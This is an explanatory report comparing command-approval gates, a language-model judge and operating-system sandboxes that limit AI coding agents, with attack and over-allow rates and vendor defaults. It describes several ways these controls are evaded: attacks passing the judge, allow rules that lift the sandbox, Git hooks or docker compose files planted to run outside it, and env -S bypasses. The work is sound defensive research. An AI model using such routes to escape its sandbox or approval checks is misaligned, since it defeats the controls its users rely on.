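Agent A is better than agent B on this test because it prompts the user less often and allows the same number of forbidden commands. Compared with A, agent C would save the user about 13 prompts per 200 harmless commands, but it allowed 16 more forbidden ones. The choice between A and C depends on how much damage those commands could do and whether a sandbox would contain it.

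The rates depend heavily on which commands are in the test. Li started with 184 read-only candidates, then removed 20 fragments that couldn't run on their own and three commands with options that work only on macOS. Counting all 184 would raise ShellPlan's figure from 15 prompts per 200 to 21, agent A's from 35 to 52, and agent B's from 46 to 62.

Most of ShellPlan's advantage in convenience disappears on recorded work. It accepted 75.2 percent of the read-only steps from the software-repair recordings, and agent B accepted 73.0 percent. That is about 50 prompts per 200 steps for ShellPlan and 54 for agent B. A team choosing a gate would learn more from replaying its own agents' commands than from either set of figures.

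### What zero out of 348 supports

On the same recordings, ShellPlan approved 348 steps under the read-only policy, and Li counted no over-allows. Five of the steps updated Git's index file, but Li had decided in advance not to count those routine updates.

Observing zero failures doesn't mean that the true rate is zero. Li gives a 95 percent upper bound of 1.09 percent, which matches the Wilson interval, a standard method for estimating a proportion. When there are no failures in *n* trials, its upper limit is

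*z*² / (*n* + *z*²) = 3.84 / (348 + 3.84) ≈ 0.0109

where *z* is 1.96 for 95 percent confidence. The result is therefore compatible with a true rate of up to about one over-allow in every 92 approved steps.

This calculation treats the steps as independent, but the 348 steps came from only 44 recordings, and an agent often repeats similar commands within one task. If each recording counts as one observation, none of the 44 had an over-allow, and the same formula gives an upper bound of 8.0 percent for the share of recordings with at least one. Some commands also produced different output when replayed. When Li kept only steps before the first difference and required both the exit code and the output to be verifiable, 58 approved steps remained. None was an over-allow, and the per-step bound rose to 6.21 percent.

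Three production agents did almost as well on these recordings. Each made four over-allows in roughly 350 approved steps, a rate of 1.1 to 1.2 percent, and an explicit deny rule would have prevented all of them. Ordinary work contains few commands that a good gate and a mediocre one would judge differently. The result also can't be used to estimate the risk from an attacker, who would search for the rare command the gate misjudges and use it every time.

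Li set the hypotheses and the scoring method before running this part of the study, which makes it harder to choose a favourable analysis afterwards. The `test=` mismatch disproved one of the predictions, that every accepted command would behave as it does in Bash.

### Using a language model as the judge

An agent can ask a language model whether a command is safe instead of parsing it. In Li's benchmark with ten models, 6 of 90 attacks succeeded against such a judge, while ShellPlan stopped them all. The 95 percent confidence interval for the judge's failure rate is 3.1 to 13.8 percent.

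The judge blocked a command in 16 of the 100 harmless runs, compared with 54 for ShellPlan. The judge is a language model, so it can consider commands that use syntax outside ShellPlan's small language. But it added about six seconds per task, and its approval is only a prediction. If the shell then runs the original text, the judge and the shell can still interpret it differently.

An agent can reduce the delay by using the judge only for commands that its rules don't settle. In OpenClaw's "auto" mode, commands on the allowlist run directly. A reviewer examines other eligible commands and can allow each one once, refuse it or ask a person. Codex has a similar optional reviewer for requests that would otherwise need a person's approval, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. If the review fails or times out, the action doesn't run.

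At ShellPlan's rate on the 161 commands, such a reviewer would examine about 15 of every 200 harmless commands instead of all of them. But it would also examine most of the attacks, because ShellPlan escalates them. Li tested ShellPlan and the judge separately, so the benchmark doesn't show how many attacks they would let through together.

### What a sandbox adds

A sandbox is a set of limits on files, network access and processes that the operating system enforces while a program runs. A gate allows or blocks `npm test` before it runs, based only on those two words, but a sandbox limits what the tests actually do, including any programs they start. As Anthropic explains, these limits still hold if an allowed command does more than you would expect from its name.

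Claude Code and Codex both use the operating system's own mechanisms, such as Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. Their defaults for commands on the user's own machine differ:

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Off until the user turns it on | On |
| Where commands can write | The working directory, a temporary directory and any directories the user has added | The workspace, which includes temporary directories |
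| Network | Only domains that have approval | None |
| Protected paths inside writable directories | Include Claude Code's settings, Git's hooks and configuration, and shell startup files | `.git`, `.agents` and `.codex` |

Without the protected paths, a command could plant code that later runs outside the sandbox. For example, it could write a Git hook inside the project, which would run when the user made a commit from an ordinary terminal.

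Li tested one agent's read-only sandbox without its command rules. None of the 116 attack commands in three test sets changed a file that Li was monitoring. In the mode that permits changes to the workspace, the sandbox still protected Git's own files but, as intended, allowed all 20 commands that changed ordinary project files. A sandbox that permits workspace changes won't stop an agent from deleting a day's uncommitted work, so the user may still want a command rule that requires approval before `rm` runs.

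Another gap is that Claude Code's sandbox lets commands read almost every file on the computer, including those that contain passwords or access keys, unless the user denies access to them. The network limits make it harder to send such a file elsewhere, but a command could still send it to an approved domain.

A sandbox can also reduce the number of approval prompts. In Claude Code's auto-allow mode, most sandboxed commands, such as searches and builds, run without approval because a mistake can affect only the files and domains the sandbox allows. Deny rules still apply, as do ask rules for particular commands such as `git push`.

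### When approval changes the sandbox

This protection is weaker if allowing a command also loosens the sandbox. Li found that in one of the eight products, an allow rule also removed the sandbox.

Claude Code, which wasn't among the eight, has a documented link between its allow rules and its sandbox. If a command fails inside the sandbox, Claude may retry it outside. An allow rule that matches the command also approves the retry, so the command can run outside the sandbox without a prompt. A user who wrote `Bash(curl *)` to avoid repeated questions may not have meant to lift the network limits as well. Setting `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to `false` turns off these retries.

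Users can also list commands that should always run outside the sandbox, such as `docker compose *`, because Docker doesn't work inside it. Claude Code then has to match the text of each command against the list, which brings back the problems of parsing. It runs a line outside the sandbox only if every command on the line matches and the line contains no `cd`, command substitution or redirection to a file. A command that begins with `unshare` always stays inside, because `unshare` can start any other program.

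A command can be risky even when the allowlist matches it correctly. `docker compose` reads its instructions from a file, which is often in the project. The agent can edit that file inside the sandbox and then run `docker compose` outside the sandbox.

Some parts of Claude Code never run inside this sandbox, including its file-editing tools, hooks and the local servers that provide extra tools. If the sandbox can't start, for example because a package is missing, Claude Code runs commands without it by default. Setting `failIfUnavailable` to `true` makes Claude Code exit instead.

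An auditor should therefore test the sandbox through the agent, with the usual allow rules in place. One test is to ask the agent to create a file in the home directory, outside the directories where it may write. Typing the file-creation command at Claude Code's `!` prompt doesn't test the sandbox, because commands typed there usually run outside it. Codex's `codex sandbox` command runs a program under the sandbox's limits, which tests the sandbox but not the approval code that decides when to use it.

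### Whether command rules are a security boundary

A security boundary should hold even against somebody trying to get past it. Anthropic and OpenClaw don't claim this for their command rules. Anthropic writes that a deny or ask rule "isn't a security boundary around the program", and recommends sandboxing for limits that must not depend on the command text. OpenClaw's security documentation describes approvals as "guardrails for operator intent", and recommends sandboxing and separate machines where an owner needs strong boundaries.

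This position affects how serious a bypass appears. The GitHub Advisory Database rates one of the `env -S` advisories medium because the defect bypassed a guardrail rather than letting an outsider log in. An owner who turned on the allowlist to guard against prompt injection might reasonably rate it higher.

Li argues that command rules can be enforceable if the agent runs the same parsed command that the gate approved. On this view, the vendors' gates are weak because they pass the text to a shell, which interprets it again, not because command rules are inherently unreliable.

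Both positions are partly right, because they concern different kinds of rule. Anthropic's warning is about rules that forbid a named program or require approval for it. Running the parsed command wouldn't remove that weakness, since Chen and Lin's denylists failed even assuming the agent matched every rule correctly. Li's guarantee is about a list of permitted programs, where anything unlisted needs approval. An exact match between the checked and executed commands makes such a list enforceable.

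The remaining disagreement is about how much useful work such a list can cover. ShellPlan's guarantee about files and programs excludes `pytest` and `npm`, which coding agents run often. For those programs, a gate can control which command starts but not what the project's code does next, so Anthropic and OpenClaw are right to recommend a sandbox.

Li doesn't propose doing without a sandbox. ShellPlan's design requires that approving a command never loosen the operating system's limits. But when Li connected ShellPlan to a production agent, ShellPlan ran its commands outside that agent's sandbox, so the experiment didn't measure how the two would work together.
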